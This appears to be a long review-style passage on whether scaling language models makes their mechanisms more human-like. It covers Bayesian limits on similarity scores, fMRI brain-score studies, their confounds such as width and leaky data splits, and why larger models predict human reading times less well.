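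Scaling doesn't consistently make outputs more human-like either. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the responses of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Newer base models predicted those responses better than older ones, but post-training made the predictions worse, and by a growing margin in newer generations. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models came closer to human ratings of meaning on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy. Reading times are another exception. Shah and colleagues cite work in which surprisal predicted them best after only about two billion training tokens.

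The best reply to the argument for divergence is that loosening a limit allows a new mechanism but doesn't require one. A system that adds numbers column by column, carrying digits as it goes, can keep using that method when it has more memory. Similarly, a larger model might keep the mechanisms of a smaller one and use its extra parameters for rare words and obscure facts.

The trend could also change direction as models grow. A small model that loses track of the subject of a long sentence differs from a fluent reader because it lacks capacity. Adding parameters might make it more like people at first, and less like them only once it could do things people can't. The argument from limits predicts divergence where a human limit keeps people from using a better method, as with the Rubik's cube. Where people already use the best method available, the argument gives no reason to expect a model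 with more computing power to abandon it.

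## The view that current comparisons cannot decide

Both sides of the debate rely on scores that measure how closely a model's behaviour or activations match a person's. People who hold the third view argue that these scores could be much the same whether or not the mechanisms are converging, so they take no side.

Their argument starts from the fact that many algorithms can compute the same function, as the two adding machines do. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. A match between a model and a person is therefore evidence that they share an algorithm only if models with other algorithms would have matched the person less well.

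### How much a match is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

odds after a match = odds before × P(match | shared algorithm) / P(match | different algorithm)

As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model shares people's algorithm for a task, at an agreed level of detail. If it does, it has a 90% chance of a high similarity score, since noise can lower the score. If it doesn't, the chance is still 60%. Out of 100 such models, 20 share the algorithm and 18 of those score high, while 80 don't share it and 48 of those score high. Only 18 of the 66 high scorers share the algorithm, so a high score raises the probability of a shared algorithm from 20% to about 27%.

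The result changes a great deal with the second of those two chances:

| Chance of a match with a different algorithm | Probability of a shared algorithm after a match | Probability after a failure to match |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 5% | 82% | 3% |

Comparing the adders' answers is like the first row, because both machines were bound to get every sum right. Checking whether sums take longer when the last digits add up to 10 or more is more like the last row. In the middle row, a failure changes the probability more than a match does.

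In real research, the chance that a model would match humans despite using a different algorithm is very hard to estimate, because it is an average over all the rival algorithms, including those nobody has thought of.

### Reasoning backwards from fit

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers often get the logic of this inference backwards. They rewrote claims from published papers as formal arguments. In a typical one, the first premise is that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do. The second is that a particular model correlates, and the conclusion is that this model does what humans do. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour (multiple realisability). Researchers can defend the reverse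 premise, that if a model does what humans do, it will correlate with human data. But inferring the mechanism from the correlation is then a fallacy called affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet, when somebody may have washed a car.

Guest and Martin describe two clocks that look identical and show the same time, but one is clockwork and the other is digital. Anyone who took the match as proof of a shared mechanism would wrongly conclude that the digital clock needs winding.

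They also point out that researchers apply the rule to successes but not to failures. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Researchers tend to respond by proposing different training or an extra component, and rarely conclude that such networks are the wrong kind of model. If failures are often more informative than matches, as in the middle row of the table, this habit makes models look more human than the evidence warrants.

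The charge of fallacy applies to deducing a conclusion from a match, not to treating the match as raising the conclusion's probability. Under the right conditions, that increase can be large. Guest and Martin accept that scientists may infer the best available explanation, but only when they have good explanations to choose from. They suspect that research on networks and brains has not reached that point.

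### When the right answer is known

Researchers can estimate how often a rival would match by replacing the brain with a system whose workings are known. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) did this in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, using networks that classify images. They first compared many of these networks with recordings from macaque visual cortex. Networks of very different designs got almost the same scores, with a standard deviation below 0.03 in three of the four brain areas, on a scale where a perfect correlation is 1.

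They then used one artificial network as the "brain" and tried to identify its design from six candidates under ideal conditions, with no noise and the correct design always among the candidates. With the usual method, a regression that predicts one system's activations from the other's, they identified the right design for most layers but not all. A network with feedback loops best predicted some layers of a network without them, so an investigator would have inferred loops that did not exist. With a second method, which compares the overall pattern of similarities between images, they always identified the right design, though sometimes by a narrow margin. Similarity scores therefore carry some information about design, but small differences between them are unreliable. These were older vision networks, and the error rate may differ for language models.

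*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated zebrafish with known wiring. An automated search found models that predicted the fish's neural activity as accurately as any other model when the test stimuli resembled those used for fitting. These models failed on new kinds of stimuli because they relied on statistical shortcuts. The search did recover the mechanism when the researchers gave it information about the circuit's structure.

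### Benchmarks and controlled experiments

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the problem to benchmarks, the standard datasets used to score and rank models. Brain-Score, for example, ranks vision networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour. For one of its datasets, experimenters showed monkeys objects in different sizes, positions and orientations. Another comes from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings to test how much people and networks rely on shape. Brain-Score averages over all these conditions, so the result omits the comparisons that could have tested a hypothesis.

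Bowers and colleagues describe a case in which a shortcut produced a good score. Marin Dujmović and others trained a network on photographs that each contained a small patch of pixels whose location revealed the object's category. The network learned to use the patch and ignore the object. With some placements, its similarity to the macaque visual cortex was about as high as that of networks trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers had chosen those placements to mirror the similarities between categories in the monkeys' brains, so the experiment shows that a completely different mechanism can produce a high similarity score, but not how often one would. Language research has possible shortcuts too, such as sentence length.

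Bowers and colleagues prefer controlled experiments, which change one thing at a time. The best of these are "severe tests", which a model is likely to fail if it is wrong in the way being tested. For example, when an image has the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, people call it a cat, while many networks call it an elephant. You can't tell from a network's Brain-Score ranking which answer it would give.

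A similar argument arose over Centaur, a 2025 model of human behaviour. Its developers further trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted those choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for individual tasks. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that Centaur proposes no cognitive mechanism. They argue that the same training could also have fitted data that no human would produce, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Traditional theories of cognition rule such data out, so finding it would count against them but not against Centaur. If Orr and colleagues are right, a good fit by itself is weak evidence that Centaur works like a person, although its activations could still contain human-like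 steps.

### Four steps from a task to a claim

Shah and colleagues divide the comparison between models and people into four stages so that researchers can see where an inference might fail. Their running example is the pattern-completion test that experimenters converted from pictures to grids of digits.

Experimenters first adapt the task by turning each shape's type, size and colour into a digit. They have to preserve the relations that make a problem hard and consider what the adaptation removes, such as a person's need to first pick out the shapes in the original picture.

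Next, researchers state the linking hypothesis. They might compare the model's answer with people's answers, or test whether the correct completion has lower surprisal than the wrong ones. They could also check whether the model's activations reflect the relations in the puzzle, or treat the length of its reasoning trace as a counterpart to human response time.

The third stage tests the fit, preferably on contrasts for which rival theories predict different results as well as on average accuracy. A model could solve as many puzzles as people do but fail on different ones.

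In the final stage, researchers compare models that differ in a known way, or remove parts of one model, to learn which features the match depends on. Comparing model sizes within a family such as Pythia is one example. Shah and colleagues say that before this stage, a match shows at most that human-like performance is possible.

The choice of link can change the verdict on a single model, even when every measurement is correct. People take longer to decide whether 8 or 9 is larger than to decide whether 2 or 9 is. Suppose a model's activations for 8 and 9 are more alike than those for 2 and 9, but it answers both questions correctly every time and writes equally long reasoning traces for them. The model shows the human pattern if more similar activations are taken to correspond to slower decisions, but not if the link is based on answers or trace length.

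Real models also produce such disagreements. Surprisal calculated from a model's middle layers sometimes fits human data better than surprisal from its last layer. In the models that Hou and colleagues tested, answer probabilities looked more human than stated confidence did.

Shah and colleagues recommend using several links and looking for agreement. This is good advice if researchers report all the results. Someone who tries four links on each of 40 layers and publishes only the best fit has had 160 chances to find a match, so a model with a different algorithm is much more likely to produce one.

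### As close as one brain to another

Even with a good link, researchers need to know how high a score should be. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the differences between individuals as the standard. In Turing's original test, a machine had to pass for a person in conversation. The new version requires both a model's behaviour and its internal representations to be as close to those of a person or animal as two individuals' are to each other.

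Researchers first choose a measure of distance between two sets of responses. They calculate the distance between every pair of brains, then between the model and each brain, and use a statistical test to compare the two groups of distances. The model passes if the test finds no difference between the groups and the model's distances are not systematically larger. If two brains typically differ by 0.40, a model that typically differs from a brain by 0.41 would probably pass, while one at 0.60 would fail with enough data.

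Researchers more often compare a model's score with how consistently one individual responds to the same stimulus than with how well different individuals agree. Different individuals agree less, so models can come closer to the second standard. Feather and colleagues put models at about 90% of the agreement between individuals on some common tests of primate vision. In language and hearing, models had not reached that standard.

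One objection is that the test can be too easy. With few people and noisy recordings, two brains may look so different that almost any model passes. Feather and colleagues accept this but blame the data, and recommend more stimuli and more recordings. A model that resembles an average brain can even be closer to individual brains than they are to each other. Scaling can also make a model fail the test, because a model with abilities beyond any person's is easy to distinguish from a person by its behaviour.

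If two networks with different algorithms both pass the test by coming as close to a brain as another brain does, researchers can't use it to choose between them. Feather and colleagues agree that science can only rule models out, so they want researchers to repeat the test with new stimuli and different measures of distance.

Models and brains are also harder to compare on language than on vision. In vision, anatomists already knew the order of the main processing stages, so researchers could check whether a network's layers lined up with them. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, note that language has no comparable map. A survey found that language neuroscientists don't even agree on the boundaries of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two best-known language regions. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that researchers currently have no criterion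 for telling a true match of mechanisms from a superficial correlation.

### Which models researchers can examine

Researchers need a model's parameters to read or change its activations. Some developers publish these parameters, and their models are called open-weight. With a closed model, outsiders can usually only send text and read the replies, sometimes with a few token probabilities. The company that built the model can read and change its activations, but it decides what to publish.

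Most comparisons of internal representations therefore use open-weight models, usually small or old ones. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko describes her group's work on similarities between brains and language models "such as GPT-2 and its successors". GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. Even the largest models that Kuribayashi and colleagues tested are far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, which have also had much heavier post-training. A trend in either direction among older models may not continue in newer ones. Researchers can run behavioural tests on closed models, but such tests reveal the least about mechanism.

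### Whether partial evidence adds up

Futrell and Mahowald reply that critics treat the current limits of research as permanent. Researchers now rely too much on English and on models that are too large or too closed, but they can change this. Futrell and Mahowald also think the evidence is accumulating. Since 2018, for example, a series of studies has tested whether models connect a word such as "what" with the gap it fills later in a sentence, as in "what she bought yesterday". Early results drew challenges, which led to better experiments.

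Fedorenko is even more optimistic and calls language models a candidate "model organism" for language, like the animals biologists study in place of people. The review *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) attributes most of the similarity between models and brains to matching function rather than matching mechanism, but still counts it as evidence that models capture important dimensions of how people represent language.

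Suzuki and Sugawara also reject an all-or-nothing standard and place explanations on a scale from "how-possibly", which show one way a thing could happen, to "how-actually", which identify the way it does happen. A model can be useful for a "how-possibly" explanation without sharing any human mechanism. For example, if a theory implies that nobody could learn a grammatical pattern without a particular innate rule, a model that learns the pattern without the rule is evidence against the theory. But evidence about what is possible doesn't settle the dispute about scaling, which is over what actually happens in people and in models.

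Under Bayes' rule, weak evidence can add up if the tests are independent. Suppose a model takes five tests like the one in the middle row of the table, and has a 90% chance of passing each if it shares the human algorithm and a 60% chance if it doesn't. If the tests are independent, passing all five raises the probability of a shared algorithm from 20% to about 65%. If a single shortcut is enough to pass all five, the last four add almost no evidence and the probability stays near 27%. If the 60% chance were instead 5%, passing just one test would raise the probability from 20% to about 82%.

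## Whether larger models predict brain activity better

Brain recordings let researchers compare models with people without relying on what either writes. People read or listen to a text, models of different sizes process the same text, and researchers check which model's activations best predict the recordings. Larger models have usually predicted them better, but in several later studies the advantage shrank or disappeared when researchers compared the models on equal terms.

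### From a story to a brain score

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby neurons. The scanner divides the brain into cubes a few millimetres wide, called voxels, and typically records a value for each voxel every two seconds. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories, which gave roughly 33,000 values per voxel.

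Antonello and colleagues gave the same stories to language models as text and saved the activations at every layer. An encoding model is a regression that predicts a voxel's activity from a weighted sum of these activations, called features. Blood oxygen lags several seconds behind neural activity, so they included each feature at delays of 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds.

For one layer and one voxel, the prediction is:

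ŷ = Xβ

X is a table with a row for every scan and a column for every feature, and β is the list of weights. With thousands of features, ordinary regression can find weights that reproduce the noise in the recordings. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large weights. It chooses β to minimise:

‖y − Xβ‖² + α‖β‖²

Here y is the recorded activity, so the left-hand part is the total squared error. The right-hand part is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a penalty, α. Suppose one set of weights has an error of 100 and squared weights that add up to 50, while a second set has an error of 110 and squared weights that add up to 5. If α is 1, the totals are 150 and 115, so ridge regression picks the second set even though it fits the recordings less well. If α is 0.1, the totals are 105 and 110.5, so it picks the first. Researchers test a range of penalties on recordings they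 have set aside and keep the one that gives the best predictions.

They then use the weights to predict brain activity for a text left out of the fitting. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, usually averaged over many voxels.

No model can reach a perfect correlation of 1 in practice, because a person's recordings differ each time they hear the same story. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect model could achieve. Antonello and colleagues used a story that each person had heard ten times:

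ceiling = 1 / √(1 + noise / (*N* × signal))

*N* is the number of hearings, "signal" is the variance that repeats from one hearing to the next, and "noise" is the variance that doesn't. If the noise is 20 times as large as the signal, the ceiling after ten hearings is 1/√3, or about 0.58. A correlation of 0.40 is then 0.40/0.58, or 69% of the ceiling.

Other researchers estimate the ceiling from how well one person's recordings can be predicted from other people's. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, did this for five sets of brain recordings and got ceilings from 0.09 to 0.56. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 means that a slight error in the ceiling changes the result a lot. One small model, SmolLM2, reached 114% of the ceiling on one dataset and never more than 5% on another, so an average over datasets like these is a rough measure at best.

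### Scores that rise with size

Antonello and colleagues tested six models from the OPT family, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Brain scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters until about 30 billion, then levelled off. The total gain was about 15%, enough to raise a correlation of 0.20 to 0.23. Fitting the regression on brain data from ten times as many stories made a much bigger difference, raising the smallest model's score by 122%.

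The amount of training text may matter too. The best LLaMA model scored about 5% higher than the best OPT model. Antonello and colleagues suspect that this is because LLaMA's developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 180 billion for OPT.

In *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024) repeated the test with 28 base models of up to 14.2 billion parameters. They averaged recordings from 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince* into a single composite brain. The correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its brain score was 0.95.

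Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also found that as models grew, their predictions of brain activity improved more in the left hemisphere than in the right. Doctors have known since the nineteenth century that language disorders mostly follow injuries to the left hemisphere, which is dominant for language in about 90% of healthy people. Yet earlier encoding models had mostly predicted the two hemispheres about equally well, as did the smallest models in this study. The same pattern of improvement with size appeared in Chinese and French listeners. When Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier analysed five English speakers individually, the trend across the whole brain was significant in three.

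This trend is harder to attribute to a richer set of features than a higher average score is, because richer features should improve predictions in both hemispheres. Recordings from the left hemisphere were somewhat more consistent from person to person, but the trend remained after correcting for this.

Electrodes placed directly on the brain can follow activity word by word, so they provide a check on fMRI. *Scale matters* (Hong et al., 2024) used recordings from epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in place for medical reasons, as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. Across models of 82 million to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones again predicted brain activity better. The trend held within the GPT-Neo family, whose models differ in size but were trained on the same text, so differences in training data cannot explain it.

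In the reviews *eLife* published with this study, one reviewer thought the plateau Hong and colleagues reported among the largest models looked more like a decline after 13 billion parameters. The reviewer also questioned their choice of electrodes. They had kept only those whose activity could be predicted from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context, so larger models may only have been tracking GloVe more closely. Hong and colleagues had chosen GloVe to avoid favouring any one language model, and both small and large language models predicted the chosen electrodes much better than GloVe did. The result may still not extend to parts of the brain that respond to context or grammar but not to individual words.

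### More parameters, more features

Larger models usually have wider layers. A layer of the smallest OPT model has 768 activations and a layer of the largest has 12,288, so the regression has 16 times as many features. Some of these features may predict a voxel's activity even if the model has learned nothing useful. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier showed this by giving every word its own list of random numbers. These lists predicted brain activity better than chance, and lists of 1,024 numbers did better than lists of 300.

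Extra width can also lower a score. Each layer of the 30-billion-parameter OPT model has 7,168 activations. With four delays each, these become 28,672 features, which is fewer than the 33,000 data points that Antonello and colleagues had. The next larger model has 9,216 activations per layer, or 36,864 features. A regression with more features than data points has no unique best fit without a penalty, and its predictions are usually worse. Antonello and colleagues think this is why the scores stopped rising at about 30 billion parameters, which would mean the plateau is mostly due to the regression rather than the models.

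Researchers have tried several ways to remove the effect of width, with different results. Hong and colleagues compressed every model's activations into 50 numbers that kept as much of the variation as possible. This lowered scores overall, but larger models still scored higher, although the reviewer noted that the largest models' scores seemed to drop the most.

AlKhamissi and colleagues instead took a fixed number of activations from each model, choosing those that responded more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Neuroscientists use the same comparison to find the language network, a set of brain regions mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond selectively to language. Across eight Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, average brain scores fell from 1 billion parameters upwards.

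AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the analysis with more activations, and the models ranked much as before. This counts against the objection that a larger model may spread the same information over more activations, so that a fixed number of them captures less of it. They may not have tested large enough models, though, since Hong and colleagues had models ten times as large.

A stricter control compares each trained model with an untrained copy that has the same design and width but random parameters. According to a review by López-Cardona and colleagues, Lin and colleagues did this with models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families, measuring only the brain activity that each trained model could predict beyond what its untrained copy predicted. The advantage of larger models shrank and in some cases reversed, so training may contribute less to the brain scores of large models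 than to those of small ones.

Subtracting everything that an untrained copy of the model predicts may be too strict a control. Even an untrained network preserves some information about its input, and a wide one preserves a good deal about which words came in what order. The subtraction therefore also removes some information that the trained model represents in a more useful form. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier avoid this problem by comparing the two hemispheres. The left-hemisphere advantage grew with size in trained models but stayed flat in untrained ones, so width alone evidently doesn't produce it.

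Having more layers may favour larger models here, as it did in comparisons between models, because researchers usually report only the best layer's score. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier picked the best layer separately for every voxel, so even a 12-layer model had 13 chances to predict each voxel well, counting the input layer.

### Gains that stop early

The developers of the Pythia models saved copies throughout training, which let AlKhamissi and colleagues separate the effect of training data from that of parameter count. They tested 34 copies of each model, spanning about 300 billion tokens of training. Brain scores barely moved for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply until about 8 billion, and then stayed level for the remaining 97% of training. The curves were very similar at every model size. SmolLM2's average score also stayed almost flat, between 0.47 and 0.54, from 250 billion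 to 4 trillion tokens.

*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, February 2026) also found that adding parameters stops improving predictions at a fairly small model size. The study tested three recent model families on brain recordings of nine people listening to stories. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters had the same average score, and the 7-billion-parameter model did no better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored clearly lower, by 0.07 on a scale where 1 is the noise ceiling. The other two families showed a similar pattern, and so did Qwen2.5 when the same people read the stories instead.

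Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier's data offer tentative evidence of the same limit. Among their ten models with more than 3 billion parameters, size no longer reliably predicted brain score, but performance at predicting text and on a test of everyday reasoning did. More parameters may therefore help only to the extent that they make a model better at language, and recent training methods let developers get the same improvement with fewer parameters.

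The plateau appeared at about 3 billion parameters for Oota and colleagues, at around 7 to 13 billion for Hong and colleagues, and at 30 billion for Antonello and colleagues. The plateau at 3 billion therefore doesn't show that a model of that size captures everything about language that the brain recordings contain. Oota and colleagues also had less brain data, fitting their regressions to 3,737 scans, about a ninth as many as Antonello and colleagues had. They let the models see only the previous 20 words of the story, so a large model's ability to keep track of a long plot could hardly have helped it.

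However, too little brain data can't be the whole explanation, because Antonello and colleagues found that larger models tended to predict brain activity better even when the regression was fitted to only an hour of recordings. These studies differ in their choice of models, context length and method of analysis, and nobody has varied these one at a time across the full range of model sizes.

### What the activations are predicting

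In an influential 2021 study, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. On one dataset, the activations of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, accounted for 100% of the variation that the noise ceiling allowed. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* to find out which properties of the text were responsible for the match.

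That dataset came from people reading short passages, with one scan after each sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences at random to the fitting set or the test set. This is a problem because fMRI signals change slowly, so scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If sentences 1, 2 and 4 of a passage are in the fitting set, a regression can predict the scan for sentence 3 using only information about which passage it came from.

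To measure the effect of random splits, Feghhi and colleagues built features that encoded only which passage a sentence belonged to and which sentences were close together in time. With random splits, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did. They also accounted for 82% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments and 63% in the other. When Feghhi and colleagues stopped dividing passages between the training and test data, GPT-2 XL's middle layers went from its worst predictors to its best.

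Even with proper splits, simple properties of the text went a long way. Feghhi and colleagues added them one at a time and calculated how much of the brain activity explained by GPT-2 XL they could account for:

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Plus a fixed list of numbers for each word | 81% | 90% |
| Plus the sense of each word ("mouse" as animal or device) | 86% | 93% |
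| Plus grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

GPT-2 XL explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in the scans, so the table shows shares of a small total. On Schrimpf's second dataset, which was recorded with electrodes, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of the variation the model explained. On the third, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance.

Untrained models also predict brain activity surprisingly well. AlKhamissi and colleagues kept whole topics out of the fitting set and still found that untrained models scored about half as well as trained ones. They attribute this to the models' design, which combines information from different words even before training. Feghhi and colleagues give a different explanation for GPT-2 XL. They found that its untrained activations reflect sentence length and position in the passage, which accounted for at least 98% of what the untrained model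 explained.

None of this directly overturns the scaling results. Antonello and colleagues tested on whole stories left out of the fitting, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier left out whole scanning sessions of about ten minutes, so neither study has the problem caused by random splits. However, Antonello and colleagues found another leak. Some voxels drift during the first minute or so of a scan, and a model's activations indicate when a story has just begun. This inflated scores by up to 20% in some areas, more than the whole gain from scaling, so they discarded the first 100 seconds of each test story.

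Feghhi and colleagues analysed small datasets and didn't compare models of different sizes. They acknowledge that the gap between simple features and language models may be much wider with more recordings per person. Still, their work suggests that a larger model may score higher only because it has more precise information about individual words, rather than because it represents sentences in context better.

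### Instruction tuning

Post-training might also change brain scores, if they depend on what a model has learned to do. In 2023, Aw and colleagues compared 25 models and found that instruction tuning (further training on instructions and good replies) raised brain scores by an average of 6%, according to López-Cardona and colleagues.

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain*. They used brain scans and eye movements from 50 people reading science articles. Because readers often jumped back to earlier words, they couldn't simply line up a model's activations with the scans. Instead, they used the model's attention weights, which determine how much information a layer takes from each earlier word, to predict brain activity at the moments when readers looked back from one word to another.

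Predictions of brain activity improved steadily from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to a LLaMA model with 65 billion, with no sign of a plateau. Instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA did no better than base models of the same size. The same pattern appeared in people listening to a Chinese audiobook. When listeners answered comprehension questions, the base version predicted brain activity better at 8 billion parameters, but the tuned version did better at 70 billion.

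The finding about instruction tuning is better supported than the finding about size. Each layer calculates several sets of attention weights in parallel, and Gao and colleagues used each set as a feature in their regression. The GPT-2 model had 20 sets per layer and the largest LLaMA model had 64, so the regression had more features for the larger model. A base model and its tuned version have the same number of sets, so the comparison between them is fair.

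There are also reasons to be cautious about the 6% gain. According to Feghhi and colleagues, Aw and colleagues split one of their three datasets at random, and GPT-2 XL performed at chance on another. But a second study in the review, by Lei and colleagues, also found that tuned models did better. Neither result came from attention weights, so instruction tuning might improve a model's activations in a way that attention weights don't show.

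Gao and colleagues studied tuning that was light by current standards. One of their tuned models, Alpaca, was trained on only 52,000 instruction examples, after its base model had been trained on a trillion tokens of text. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the much heavier post-training of recent models.

### Grammar, knowledge and brain regions

Brain scores level off early in training, but models keep getting better at many tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, such as which verb form goes with which subject. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes knowledge and reasoning.

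They measured formal competence with tests that mostly check whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. For functional competence they used six tests of world knowledge, social and physical reasoning, and common sense. Formal scores rose early and levelled off, much as brain scores did, while functional scores kept rising. Formal competence therefore predicted brain scores better than functional competence did. Untrained models also fit this account, since they scored slightly better than chance on the formal tests but not on the functional ones.

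AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly encodes linguistic form. This agrees with evidence that people with damage confined to these regions can lose language and still do arithmetic or reason about other people's thoughts. However, any two abilities that develop early and then level off will correlate, even if neither depends on the other.

Oota and colleagues came closer to an experiment by compressing trained models. They either stored each parameter less precisely or set the smallest parameters to zero. Compression often damaged the models' handling of grammar and word forms, but brain scores hardly changed except under one method. Zeroing half the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model lowered its brain score only from 0.92 to 0.91. If grammatical knowledge produced high brain scores, damaging it should have lowered them more reliably. Conversely, models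 with about 1 billion parameters did well on many of the language tests but had low brain scores.

Studies may disagree about size partly because they examined different brain regions. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found the strongest effects of size in the left angular gyrus, the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex, which help people follow the meaning of a story but are not specific to language. Oota and colleagues also found that size mattered most in regions that combine meaning across sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for effects of size only in the language network, where they argue that a model's growing knowledge of the world should make little difference. The choice of regions can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also found gains, though smaller ones, in the classic language regions.

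"More like the brain" may be too coarse a description. A larger model may improve predictions of how people follow a plot but add little to predictions of how they process the form of a sentence. Testing this properly would require brain recordings of people doing tasks that strongly engage their reasoning, with a separate measurement for each item. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the public datasets don't include such recordings.

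### From a better prediction to a shared mechanism

Accurate prediction of a voxel's activity shows that the language model contains related information and that a weighted sum of its activations can extract it. Antonello and colleagues argue further that an encoding model that predicts brain activity accurately for a wide range of new texts must use representations similar to the brain's. This is too strong even as a claim about representations, because the regression can combine thousands of activations in whatever proportions fit a voxel best. The same information can also be part of different algorithms, like the last digit that both adding machines hold.

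The test also barely penalizes a model for activations that have no counterpart in the brain, because the regression can give them weights near zero. Suppose a small model has 700 activations that help to predict the brain and 68 that don't, while a large one has 1,000 that help and 11,288 that don't. The large model could score higher even though over 90% of its representation is unlike anything in the recordings. Brain scores can therefore rise while models become less like the brain overall, as long as larger models keep the human-like part and add other things to it.

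Hong and colleagues found some evidence for a pattern like this. In larger models, the layer that best predicted brain activity came earlier relative to the model's depth. They suggest that models first build a general representation of the text and then specialise in predicting the next token. Larger models seem to build that representation in about as many layers as smaller ones, which leaves them with many more layers afterwards. These later layers may do something increasingly unlike human language processing, or they may do little.

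In the smallest GPT-Neo model, early layers best predicted activity in regions near the auditory cortex and later layers best predicted activity in frontal regions, which roughly matches the order in which the brain processes speech. In the largest model, most electrodes were best predicted by a layer in the first quarter of the network, and the ordering was visible only among electrodes best predicted by a layer in the first half. A model that shared the brain's algorithm should preserve the order of its steps, so this is also evidence against larger models following the brain's sequence more closely, even though they predict its activity better.

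Behavioural evidence adds to the doubt. Early in training, the Pythia models' brain scores rose together with their fit to human reading times. After about 2 billion tokens the two measures diverged, and in the larger models they eventually moved in opposite directions. AlKhamissi and colleagues infer that the models had begun to use mechanisms unlike those of human readers. The recordings alone can't establish that, but a model that was coming to read as people do ought to improve on both measures.

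## Why larger models predict reading times worse

In English, surprisal from larger models usually predicts word-by-word reading times less accurately than surprisal from smaller ones. The split between brain scores and reading times in the Pythia models fits this pattern. The pattern is probably the best-documented way in which adding parameters makes a model's output less human-like, and researchers disagree about whether it reveals anything about mechanism.

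### From surprisal to reading time

Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the effort of processing a word grows with its surprisal. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) states the theory more precisely, with reading time as a linear function of surprisal under the reader's own expectations. Nobody can observe those expectations directly, so researchers substitute the probabilities of a trained language model. The best substitute is the model whose probabilities are closest to a reader's, which is not necessarily the model that predicts text best.

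Researchers collect reading times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each word, and the computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera follows the eyes. A common measure is gaze duration, the time the eyes spend on a word before they first leave it.

A typical regression looks like this:

reading time = β₀ + β₁ × surprisal + β₂ × length + β₃ × frequency + the same three terms for each of the two previous words + error

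Length and frequency are there because people read long and rare words more slowly whatever the context. The terms for previous words are there because the effort of one word often spills over onto the next. Researchers fit the regression with and without the word's surprisal, and calculate the difference:

gain = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without surprisal

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the regression assigns to people's actual reading times. Gains per word are tiny. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) reports an average gain of about 0.006 across ten models and eight English datasets, which makes each reading time about 0.6% more probable. Over 10,000 words, the gains add up to about 59, which makes the reading times as a whole more than 10²⁵ times as probable.

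### Smaller models fit better

For years, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. Then Oh and Schuler (2022) tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model's predictions improved the fit to reading times the most, and the improvement shrank with each increase in model size.

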